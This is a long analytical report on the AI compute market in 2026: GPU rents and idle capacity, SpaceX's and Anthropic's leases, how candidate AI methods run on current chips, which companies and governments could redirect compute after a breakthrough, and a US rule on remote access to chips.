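Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimates that customers in China gave up perhaps 1 gigawatt of capacity, three times SemiAnalysis's figure. One gigawatt of GB200s is about 1.2 million H100e, which would be 2 percent of the world's stock if that stock tripled again in 2026, to about 60 million H100e. That is too little to end a general shortage, and Puklowski agrees, but it is a lot for a short-term market in which few chips trade.

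Elon Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that the market had split in two, with large, fast-networked clusters still getting more expensive and only slower-networked clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips getting cheaper. Musk rents out large clusters, so he benefits if people believe this. The claim is still plausible, because a lab planning a large training run can't replace one big cluster with a dozen small ones in different places. If he is right, the spare capacity was in the chips that would help least with a sudden scale-up. But SemiAnalysis also found that customers could now book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, four times Musk's threshold, so at least some large clusters were available to anyone who could wait two months.

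Rents had not collapsed by early December. Ornn's head of markets called the dip a one-time event. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to November 28, rents rose for the B200, H100 and H200 and fell for the B300. An H100's owner needs $1.24 or less to cover running costs, and every rent in the table is at least twice that. Leaving a working chip unrented therefore meant giving up a good deal of money, so it's unlikely that many owners did so by choice. This reasoning doesn't apply to chips whose customers have already paid for them.

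### SpaceX as landlord and tenant

SpaceX is the best-documented case because it rents out some capacity, uses some itself and has described its plans publicly. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026, and the rent rises from $1.25 billion a month to $3.1 billion in December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026). Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029.

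Anthropic can leave its lease with SpaceX fairly soon. Its prospectus says the initial terms of some of the contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (自由時報, 2026, *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200*). In November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk first replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the chips back, but a few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more.

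SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic won't keep 50,000 of the H200s it rents from SpaceX, but neither company had confirmed this by November 27. The chips become available in early 2027. SpaceX is asking $5 an hour per chip, 23 percent below the $6.53 on Ornn's index, so it seems to expect rents to fall further. At that price, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of what Anthropic pays SpaceX.

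Anthropic's reason is unknown, but it more likely wants to replace old chips with newer ones than to reduce its compute, because it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at high prices in the third quarter. The H200s aren't idle yet, and would become idle only if SpaceX found neither a tenant nor a use for them when the lease ends.

SpaceX cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell chips to between $10 and $12 an hour, about what Anthropic and Google pay. Small customers had been paying extra because they could hardly get chips at all, so the cut shows that this particular shortage had eased, but not that SpaceX had many idle chips. The company rents mostly on short contracts and expects a large delivery of new chips in 2027, so it has more reason than most providers to fill its capacity early. SemiAnalysis had assumed a rent of about $12 an hour for the GB300 and still expects new Blackwell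 sites to earn good returns.

In early December, the same company was looking for chips to rent. Musk wrote that SpaceX urgently needed capacity to run its Grok models, so that it could use every unrented chip in Colossus 2 for training. He wanted only GB300s that were already running. 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026) explains that this means racks with power, liquid cooling and a fast network, working inference software, and secure separation from other customers.

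So SpaceX was short of one kind of capacity while it marketed another. In December, it couldn't use the H200s for Grok because Anthropic still had them, and the new sites weren't finished. An outsider would have concluded from the price cuts alone that SpaceX had too many chips, and from Musk's request alone that it had too few.

Even an owner in this position can waste chips. Udinmwen reports that Musk warned SpaceX's engineers that they could be fired for "wasting GPUs", because Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same capacity. Musk would have had little reason to say so if every chip had been doing useful work. Outsiders could not have learned about the waste from rents or revenue.

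### What earnings and customers' spending show

Companies that sell capacity or equipment still reported a shortage in late November. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said demand was growing faster than the industry could build. Dell raised its profit forecast for the year by 16 percent, and its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said the shortage would be larger in 2027 than in 2026.

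These statements are reasonable evidence that customers were still signing contracts, but poor evidence that the chips were busy. CoreWeave earns nearly all its revenue from committed contracts, so its revenue doesn't show how much customers use the chips. Dell's orders show what customers plan to install, possibly months later. Both companies also benefit when investors believe there is a shortage.

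Adding up the industry's rental income can overstate how much capacity is in use, because the same chip can be counted twice. When a startup sublets servers that it rents from a cloud company, both companies record revenue from them. The error would grow in a downturn, when more customers try to sublet.

Some people in finance expect the shortage to end, but forecasts like theirs are better evidence about future surpluses than about chips that are idle now. A trading head at Goldman Sachs named excess supply as the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power and permits. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to fall by 28 percent in 2028, to $758 billion.

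Outsiders can also gauge demand from what the labs' customers spend. Ramp, which manages corporate expenses, sees what tens of thousands of American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Their spending on tokens rose 42 percent in July, but only 1.5 percent in August and September combined and 1.65 percent in October. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks much office work doesn't need smarter models, so further price cuts bring in little new use. But in the week to November 15, spending was 12 percent higher than a month earlier.

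*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48 percent on Ornn's index, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. A company that rents B200s and sells tokens at those prices would have to sell almost 2.9 times as many tokens per chip to cover the same share of its rent. Better software and smaller models can provide part of that increase, but a company that still fell short would have reason to rent fewer chips.

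But the labs' chips can stay in use even if customers' spending grows slowly. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research, which Ramp's data doesn't cover.

### Do most company-owned GPUs sit idle?

The headline of a TechRadar opinion column, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), refers to GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia makes) owned by ordinary businesses. It doesn't define "idle", and different definitions can give very different percentages.

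Suppose a company owns 100 GPUs and has assigned 80 of them to its teams. Those 80 run programs half the time, at an eighth of their peak speed. The fleet is 20 percent idle if idle means unassigned, and 60 percent idle if it means the share of time in which chips run nothing. The fleet performs 5 percent of the operations it could at peak speed, so it is 95 percent idle if idle means unused computing capacity.

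A chip running far below its peak speed may still have no room for other work. The H100 in the earlier example reached about 4 percent of its peak with long texts, but its owner couldn't use any of the other 96 percent for a training run because the memory was full.

The measurements by Nvidia, Gao and colleagues, and Ant Group are less extreme. Only Ant's figure, at most 38 percent of chip time, measures capacity that owners could lend out. None of these fleets is typical of a bank or manufacturer that bought a few servers, so a high idle share at such companies is quite possible.

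Even if many chips in ordinary companies were idle, they would matter little for the overhang. They sit in small groups behind separate networks and security rules, so a lab could not combine them for one large training run, and it would need an agreement with each owner to run copies of a model on them.

### What power data can show

Electricity use is the most direct evidence of what the hardware is doing, but idle servers still draw a lot of power. The imaginary lab's 200,000 H100s would draw about 291 megawatts at full load, or 1,453 watts each with their share of supporting equipment. According to Jensen and colleagues, an H100's own draw falls by about 80 percent when it pauses, or from 700 to 140 watts. If every chip paused and the other equipment kept drawing the same power, the site would still draw about 179 megawatts, or 61 percent of its full load. The true figure would be somewhat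 lower because the cooling system would have less heat to remove.

| State of the site | Power | Share of full load |
|---|---|---|
| All chips working at full power | 291 MW | 100% |
| 14,000 chips idle | 283 MW | 97% |
| Half the chips idle | 235 MW | 81% |
| All chips idle but switched on | 179 MW | 61% |

A meter reading could not reveal the lab's usual 7 percent of idle chips, because the load varies by more than 3 percent for other reasons. A reading of 81 percent could mean that half the chips were idle, or that all of them were doing work that needs less power. High readings can also mislead, because some sites run useless calculations to keep their power use steady. A meter is much better at showing that an owner has switched off a whole site, because the load drops to nearly nothing.

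Satellite images provide even less detail about use. Epoch AI combines them with permits to work out when a data center is finished and how much power it could draw, which sets an upper limit on the chips in operation. An infrared image might show heat from the cooling equipment, but idle servers would give off heat too.

Power data are most useful for finding chips that nobody has connected yet. CoreWeave's own figures, for example, show 1.7 gigawatts in operation and more than 4.6 under contract. 快科技 reports that Amazon had not put into use GB300 racks it bought the year before for $5 billion. At Epoch AI's typical prices, $5 billion buys about 170 megawatts of computing hardware, or about 200,000 H100e. Such racks don't count as idle compute here because they aren't installed, and they don't hold down rents because customers can't use them until they have power.

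## Would today's chips suit a different kind of AI?

Installed chips add to an overhang only if the new method runs reasonably well on them. Most of the methods researchers are studying as successors to pretraining do, partly because researchers developed them on current chips. A method that runs badly on these chips could eliminate most of the overhang, though its developers could still use the buildings and power connections.

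### What AI chips do best

AI chips specialize in multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A transformer consists mostly of such multiplications, with steps in between that take less computation, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the result. With n = 4,096, that is 137 billion operations on 50 million numbers, so the chip can load each input number once and use it thousands of times. The order of the work is also fixed in advance, so the chip can load the next block of numbers while it multiplies the current one.

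Halving the number of bits used to represent each number also roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). By that rule, a method that needed 32-bit numbers would run at no more than a quarter of the 8-bit speed. Today's chips are also poorly suited to a method that reads numbers from scattered places in memory, or one that consists of many small steps that have to wait for each other.

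### From flexible to fixed designs

GPUs are the most flexible of the common AI chips, because programmers can use them for almost any work that splits into parallel pieces. Nvidia, which makes most of them, supplied more than 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are built around systolic arrays, grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbors. These arrays multiply large matrices very efficiently but are less convenient for other work. Google has also begun making more specialized TPUs. It used to release a new TPU every two years, but it introduced two in 2026 and then announced two more variants in November, according to 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)TPU一年扩容至四款，剑指英伟达！机构预计2028年相关销售额将突破1350亿美元* (2026).

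Some chips only do inference. Leaving out training circuits saves power or makes room for more inference circuits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026). The startup Groq built its chips around a small amount of very fast memory, and Nvidia licensed the technology in a $20 billion deal (Techzine, *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*, 2026). Each Groq 3 chip reads its memory at 150 trillion bytes a second, about 45 times as fast as an H100, but has only 500 megabytes of it. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, so a model the size of Reflection's Beam would fill about four racks at 8 bits per parameter. Nvidia sells these racks for use alongside its Rubin GPUs.

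Etched, another startup, first planned a chip called Sohu that could run only transformers. Etched said that leaving out the control circuits needed for other kinds of model made room for more arithmetic circuits, and that Sohu would reach over 90 percent of its peak speed, compared with about 30 percent for a GPU. The company later switched to inference chips that support several kinds of model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). The switch is weak evidence that customers want some flexibility, though Etched may have had other reasons.

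The Canadian startup Taalas took specialization furthest, with a chip that has a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired into its circuits, so a successor method could not use it at all. The company expects the chip to produce almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user (heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*).

| Chips | What they can run | State in 2026 | Share of capacity shipped in late 2025 |
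|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Almost any parallel program | Mass production | 70.5% |
| Google TPUs | Training and inference, mostly matrix multiplication | 2 million H100e shipped in the third quarter | 21.6% |
| Amazon Trainium | Training and inference, mostly matrix multiplication | More than a million chips run Claude | 4.9% |
| Groq 3 | Inference | Full production by August | – |
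| Etched | Inference | First customer rack installed in July | – |
| Taalas HC1 | One model | Demonstration chip | – |

The shares are based on quarterly figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which cover only the five largest designers. Huawei accounts for the remaining 3 percent. The TPU figure for 2026 comes from Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Nearly all the capacity shipped in late 2025 could therefore train new kinds of models as well as run them. The overhang would be less useful for a new method if inference-only chips made up a large share of later orders.

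These shares are based only on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI notes that chips also differ in memory and software, and that H100e comparisons are most accurate for training. If a successor depended mainly on memory speed, the same chips would rank quite differently.

### The hardware lottery

The chips also influence which methods researchers find. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, were much better at it. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a year later another group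 did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

Researchers looking for a successor to pretraining today test their ideas on GPUs and TPUs. The ideas that look promising will mostly be ones that run well on those chips, so the chips already installed would probably suit the successor.

Researchers may overlook a good idea because it runs slowly on today's chips. Suppose a lab tests two new methods. The first runs at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed and the second at 3 percent, so the first gets ten times as many operations per chip-hour. Even if the second needs only a third as many operations for the same result, it will take more than three times as many chip-hours, and the lab will probably drop it. Hooker reports this problem with capsule networks, a design for recognizing images that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

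It is hard to predict which ideas will lose out this way. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) named text diffusion as a method that might be better in the long run but lacked efficient hardware. A year later, a diffusion model was generating text several times faster than a conventional model on the same GPU.

### How candidate methods run on current chips

State-space models and other recurrent networks summarize earlier text in a state of fixed size, so they don't need the growing KV cache that limited the H100 in the earlier example to 46 long sequences. Updating the state one token at a time would leave most of a chip unused, but designs such as Mamba-2 use a linear update, which lets the chip process whole chunks of text as matrix multiplications. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching* (2026) reports that Mamba-2 reached 15 percent of a TPU's peak speed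 while processing a single prompt, the most that the chip's memory bandwidth allowed, and used up to 64 percent of that bandwidth while generating text. The Mamba-2 models tested had at most 2.7 billion parameters, but *StateFlow* (2026) describes training recurrent models of up to 32 billion parameters on 32 A100s.

Chips can't group nonlinear updates in this way, because each step depends on the exact result of the last. *DS3M* (2026), a method for modeling physical systems, keeps the steps in order and fills the chip by working on many separate training examples at once. This helps only if there are enough examples and each example's state is small enough for the chip to handle many at once.

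Diffusion language models revise all the tokens in a passage together, over several passes. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), one pass takes 13.56 milliseconds on an H100 and yields an average of 19.74 tokens, or 1,456 tokens a second for a single user. Gemma 4, a comparable model that generates text in order, produces 204 tokens a second, or 303 if it also predicts several tokens ahead. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) gives a formula that helps explain the difference:

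tokens per second = operations per second / operations per token

Diffusion gives the chip more arithmetic to do each time it reads the weights, which increases the operations per second, but it also needs more operations per token because it processes each token several times. With one user, a conventional model leaves so much of the chip's arithmetic speed unused that diffusion generates tokens faster. From about 32 simultaneous requests, the conventional model produces more tokens in total. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) predicts that diffusion will win the hardware lottery for inference, but the advantage could be small for RL rollouts, which labs can generate in large batches.

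Sparse models do less arithmetic because they use only some of their parameters at a time. Mixture-of-experts models such as Beam activate whole blocks of parameters, which suits current chips fairly well. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) reports over 80 percent of peak speed for inference with such models on the company's own chips.

Scattered sparsity, in which individual weights are zero, is much harder to exploit. Suppose 90 percent of a model's weights are zero, in random positions, and the chip multiplies blocks of 16 by 16. It can skip a block only if all 256 weights in it are zero, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. The chip therefore does practically all the arithmetic it would do if none of the weights were zero. Hooker wrote in 2020 that the hardware of the time didn't support this kind of sparsity, but expected new chips or specialized code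 to fix that.

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning while people use it. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), the model reads a stretch of text, then makes extra passes that store information in "fast weights" before it reads on. On an H200, training with four passes runs at about a quarter of the speed of training with one. The stretches must be processed in order, but this adds little time if each is long enough to keep the chip busy. The method is therefore slow because it needs more arithmetic, not because it suits the chip badly.

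A model that changed all its weights for each customer would suit today's chips much less well. In the earlier example, a model with 10 billion parameters took 20 gigabytes, so an H100 could hold only three private copies and still have room for the text. The chip also couldn't read the weights once for many customers, so generation would run at about 0.3 percent of peak speed. Sharing most weights and changing only a small part for each customer would avoid most of this loss.

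World models predict how an environment will change and how actions affect it, often in the form of video. Developers can build them from transformers, diffusion models or recurrent networks, and how well they suit today's chips depends largely on that choice. Video also requires a lot of output. A model that produced 24 frames a second, at 1,000 tokens per frame, would need to generate 24,000 tokens a second for one user, which would take about 16 H100s at DiffusionGemma's speed.

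Spiking networks imitate biological neurons more closely than standard neural networks do. Each unit sends a signal only when its input passes a threshold, and a neuromorphic chip saves energy by working only when there is a signal. For each signal, a GPU would have to read a few numbers from unpredictable places in memory, so these networks probably suit current chips worst of all the candidates here. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) avoids this problem by reformulating a brain-inspired network as a state-space model that can train on many tokens in parallel. Such a network can use existing chips well but may lose the energy savings of spiking.

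| Candidate | Main operation | Limiting resource | Measured speed on current chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrent models | Updating a fixed-size state in chunks | Memory speed | 15% of peak reading a prompt; up to 64% of memory speed when generating |
| Nonlinear recurrent models | Updating the state step by step | Steps that must wait for each other | – |
| Diffusion language models | Revising many tokens together | Arithmetic | 1,456 tokens a second for one user on an H100 |
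| Mixture-of-experts models | Multiplying by selected blocks of weights | Memory size and communication | 21% of peak in Beam's pretraining |
| Models with scattered sparsity | Skipping individual zero weights | Irregular memory access | – |
| Continual learning with fast weights | Extra passes that update some weights | Arithmetic | A quarter of the speed with four passes instead of one, on an H200 |
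| World models | Predicting video or other future states | Arithmetic | Varies with the underlying model |
| Spiking networks | Sending occasional signals between units | Irregular memory access | – |

### How poor fit shrinks an overhang

Suppose a developer has a million chips that run pretraining at 30 percent of peak speed, and a new method reaches only 3 percent:

1,000,000 × 3% / 30% = 100,000

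For the new method, the million chips are equivalent to 100,000 chips running at the old utilization, so the overhang falls by 1 on the logarithmic scale. The imaginary lab's overhang would drop from 1.00 to zero, so even with all 200,000 chips it could do no more operations than in its largest run so far. With a smaller mismatch that left utilization at 15 percent, the lab would still have an overhang of 0.70.

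This calculation counts operations, and a better method may need fewer of them. If the method that runs at 3 percent needed a hundredth of the operations for the same result, the lab's chips would still produce ten times as much with it as with the old method. Poor fit would therefore rule out a method only if its other advantages were too small to compensate.

### Writing code for a new method

Better code can sometimes remove part of the mismatch. Researchers usually build the first version of a new method from standard operations in a software library. The chip runs each operation as a separate program, called a kernel, and writes the result to memory before the next one starts. Specialists can combine several operations into one kernel, which avoids much of this memory traffic. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026), a newer state-space design, needed a custom kernel with three phases.

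A kernel for one kind of chip usually won't run on another. Developers typically release Mamba-2 with kernels for Nvidia's chips, so using it on TPUs requires a separate version. *Compiler-First State Space Duality* avoids this by writing the model in standard operations and letting a compiler combine them. The same code ran on a TPU and on an Nvidia L40S, and its perplexity was within 0.0005 of the hand-written version's. The paper came out about two years after Mamba-2, which was released in 2024. That delay is a poor guide to how long the programming took, because developers with Nvidia chips had little need for a portable version.

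The time needed to implement a method depends on how unusual it is. A first version that runs slowly might take days to write if the library already has the right operations, but tuning it for a large cluster would probably take weeks or months. Reflection's engineers had to fix their software partway through pretraining Beam, even though it was a fairly conventional model.

AI agents should shorten this work considerably. A program can check a kernel by comparing its output with the slow version's and measuring its speed, so agents can try many variants without waiting for a person. In the TasteVal study, agents already wrote and ran all the code for the experiments. Agents will probably save less time on faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together, because each test needs a large part of the cluster. The hardware also limits how fast an H100 can read its memory, however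 good the code is.

If better code raised the new method from 3 to 15 percent of peak speed, the million chips in the example would be equivalent to 500,000 chips instead of 100,000. Better code alone could thus create a large overhang for a method that had looked too slow for existing hardware.

### Reusing the site for new chips

An AI method might run so poorly on existing chips that its developers would need a new chip design. Hooker estimated that developing a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said the company took three years to deliver its first rack from scratch and that the next would take much less time.

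An owner that could keep everything at the old site except the computing hardware would still save about $14 billion per gigawatt at Epoch AI's typical prices. It would also avoid the wait for a power connection, which can take longer than designing a new chip.

Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat. If that continued, a site that housed $30 billion of the old chips could power about $30 billion of new ones. The new chips would also do more computation per watt. Nvidia's B200, for example, does about three times as much per watt as the A100, which came out four years earlier. A chip specialized for the new method might improve by more or less than that.

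Owners might have to replace some of the equipment inside the building. Etched, for instance, designs its own racks, voltage regulators and cold plates, the metal parts that carry heat from the chips to the coolant. An owner that switched from air-cooled servers to such racks would have to install new pipes and pumps, but could do so while the manufacturer was still making the chips.

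## Who could redirect the most compute after a breakthrough?

If a new method runs well on installed chips, the companies that can move the most chips from other work could scale it up first. At the end of 2025, Google was probably in the best position. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of Google's share. OpenAI may have used slightly more compute than DeepMind, but it rented nearly all of it and had no older business to take chips from.

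### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Several companies can have a claim on the same chip. CoreWeave might own one and rent it to Microsoft, which rents it on to OpenAI. OpenAI then decides from day to day what the chip does, and the other two get a say only when their contracts end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts such a chip as a cloud company's, even if a lab uses it around the clock. To see what the labs themselves could reassign, it is better to look at use, which Epoch AI estimates separately for December 2025:

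| Lab | H100e used | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

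The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each company's fleet goes to its frontier lab. The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's operating capacity if the total was 16 million H100e, or 51 percent if it was 12 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't control all the chips that run their models. Microsoft and Amazon operate some of them to sell access to the models through their own cloud services, so neither lab could use these chips for a training run. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise each lab's total by roughly 25 percent.

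OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown much faster than the industry. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expected each of them to have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026, up from about 2 GW or less at the start of the year. He estimated that together they would get about 30 percent of the capacity added that year. If the working total tripled from 16 to 48 million H100e, the two labs would then have about 12.5 million, or 26 percent, compared with 18 percent a year earlier. This conversion is rough because Patel's figures are in gigawatts, and newer chips do more computation per watt.

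Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had bought about 5 million H100e by the end of 2025, nearly 4 million of it in its own TPUs. Microsoft had a little under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five companies owned 71 percent of the world's total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

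### What the rest of the chips do

Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including companies that pay to use Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with advertising, search and video recommendations. By outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta divided its compute about equally between frontier AI and the recommender systems behind its feeds and ads, though it has probably shifted toward frontier AI since then. Chips elsewhere are used to train and run smaller developers' models, to serve open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to support work on images, sound, biology and robotics.

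A lab with a promising method could try to rent some of this capacity, and it could probably outbid the present users. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, whereas Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million in revenue per megawatt. If Anthropic diverted 1 GW from its customers for three months, it would lose up to $12.5 billion in revenue. Renting another gigawatt for that time would cost about $2.5 billion to $3.8 billion at the usual rates. A lab would therefore want to rent other companies' chips before diverting many that serve its own customers.

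It might not find enough of them. Long contracts tie up most new capacity, so only a small part of the stock comes free each quarter. Even so, if users outside the five labs gave up a tenth of their roughly 10 million H100e, that would match what Meta's lab had at the end of 2025. Prices would rise well before they gave up that much. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take about 70 percent of the world's compute in 2028, and he doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much at all.

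### Google and Meta could displace their own work

Google had about 4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. DeepMind had 1.58 million of these, leaving 2.4 million for everything else. If Google and OpenAI had both learned of a new method at that point and diverted three-quarters of their labs' compute to it, OpenAI would have freed 1.3 million H100e and DeepMind 1.2 million. If Google had also diverted a quarter of its other compute, it would have freed 1.8 million in total, more than all of OpenAI's compute.

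Redirecting that last quarter would be expensive, since recommender systems are, according to Epoch AI, highly lucrative for both Google and Meta. Google also has contracts with its cloud customers. Meta has no cloud business, so it would need fewer outside agreements to redirect its chips. It could presumably run smaller recommender models for a few months and accept lower advertising revenue.

Neither company could start without the method, but both have strong research labs that could develop or reproduce it. If the first code ran only on Nvidia chips, Google might begin with its Nvidia chips, about a fifth of its fleet, while its engineers adapted the code to TPUs.

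### A lab that rents under long contracts

Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The main contracts run for between one and 20 years. While a contract lasts, Anthropic can usually switch the chips from serving customers to training without displacing another tenant. Its future capacity is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026, *Anthropic, Amended*) count $213.8 billion of the commitments as either open to termination or conditional on factors such as a supplier's financing.

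Anthropic's chips come from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can't easily combine them all in one training run. But it has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip at one of its cloud suppliers. After a breakthrough, it could use this software to move customers to other sites and free a large block of identical chips. The largest such block may be Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, which had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Under the imaginary lab's assumptions, that site could perform 1.2 × 10^27 operations in three months, about 12 times the upper limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models released in 2026.

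If Anthropic then wanted more capacity, it would have to ask its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the compute it uses. They would learn a good deal from a sudden request for several hundred thousand chips. Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on them by leasing data centers through other partners, with $125.2 billion in rent due over five years.

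### Cloud companies and owners with spare chips

A cloud company with many small customers owns its chips, but its customers have paid for the right to decide what runs on them. If the company rented out 300,000 chips on one-year contracts with evenly spaced end dates and then stopped renewing them, 25,000 chips would become available each month, or 75,000 after three months. These chips would probably be scattered across several sites, so the company would have to move the remaining customers before it could assemble a large cluster. It could free chips faster by breaking contracts, but it would then owe compensation and lose customers who need reliable service.

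Most cloud companies would also need researchers who can train a frontier model. Microsoft and Amazon have their own labs, but Epoch AI considers them much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. A company without such a lab could profit most quickly from a breakthrough by freeing whatever chips it could and charging the discoverer a high price for them.

SpaceX comes closest to having spare capacity but no leading model. It can take back the chips it leases to Anthropic by giving notice, and it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e. It also has a lab and a model, Grok, to build on. Ending the lease would cost SpaceX only the rent, far less than Anthropic would lose by turning away customers. SpaceX could therefore be among the cheapest places to free a large cluster, either for its own use or for a lab that paid enough. To use the cluster itself, SpaceX would first have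 to learn the new method, which its rivals could also learn during the notice period.

### What governments could direct

American companies own at least 71 percent of the world's AI compute, counting only the five largest. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, or a little more than 1 million H100 equivalents, split among many companies. Their combined total is less than Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic alone. Smuggled chips would add to it, but Grunewald and Fist's estimate of over 100,000 for 2024 is small compared with a world stock of 20 million. Patel expects China to get less than 10 percent of new compute.

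That leaves at most about 24 percent for everyone else. This includes other American companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, so European and Gulf companies together must have owned well under a quarter. Epoch AI counts chips by where their owner is headquartered. Because American hyperscalers build many data centers abroad, more chips are located in Europe and the Gulf than companies there own. A host government can refuse permits or power to an American-owned data center, but it would have trouble running a frontier training job there without the owner's staff and software.

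The largest known sites are in the United States. One is Project Rainier, and another is SpaceX's pair of Colossus data centers in Memphis, which together had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. All of China's chips combined would provide about twice as much compute as either, but they would be hard to use for a single training run because they are spread across many locations and include both Huawei and Nvidia chips.

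The United States government owns few of the chips it might want to use. Its broadest tool for directing the others is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. The law has allowed presidents to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders when national defense requires it. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. A president could try to use it to obtain a large block of computing time, though the company could challenge the order in court. The government would also find it harder to obtain a working method this way than to obtain chips, since it would still depend on the lab's researchers to put the chips to use.

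China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property after it declares a mobilization, and the government can informally pressure companies even without declaring one. Under the European Union's Chips Act, the European Commission can require certain chip factories to fill priority orders in a supply crisis, but this would not free any chips already in data centers. Gulf governments may not need a special law, because they own or have close ties to their main AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. However, they need American licenses to import advanced chips.

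### The rule on remote access

A government can also redirect compute by forbidding someone to use it. On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows the center will provide significant compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies with Chinese owners higher up the ownership chain. Online stores and social media companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems.

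"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export officials calculate this score by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

score of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In three months, 760 H100s at 30 percent utilization perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half of what Epoch AI estimates the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. The threshold rules out frontier training on rented chips but allows small experiments. A customer can't avoid it by splitting a job among linked data centers, because the rule counts them as one.

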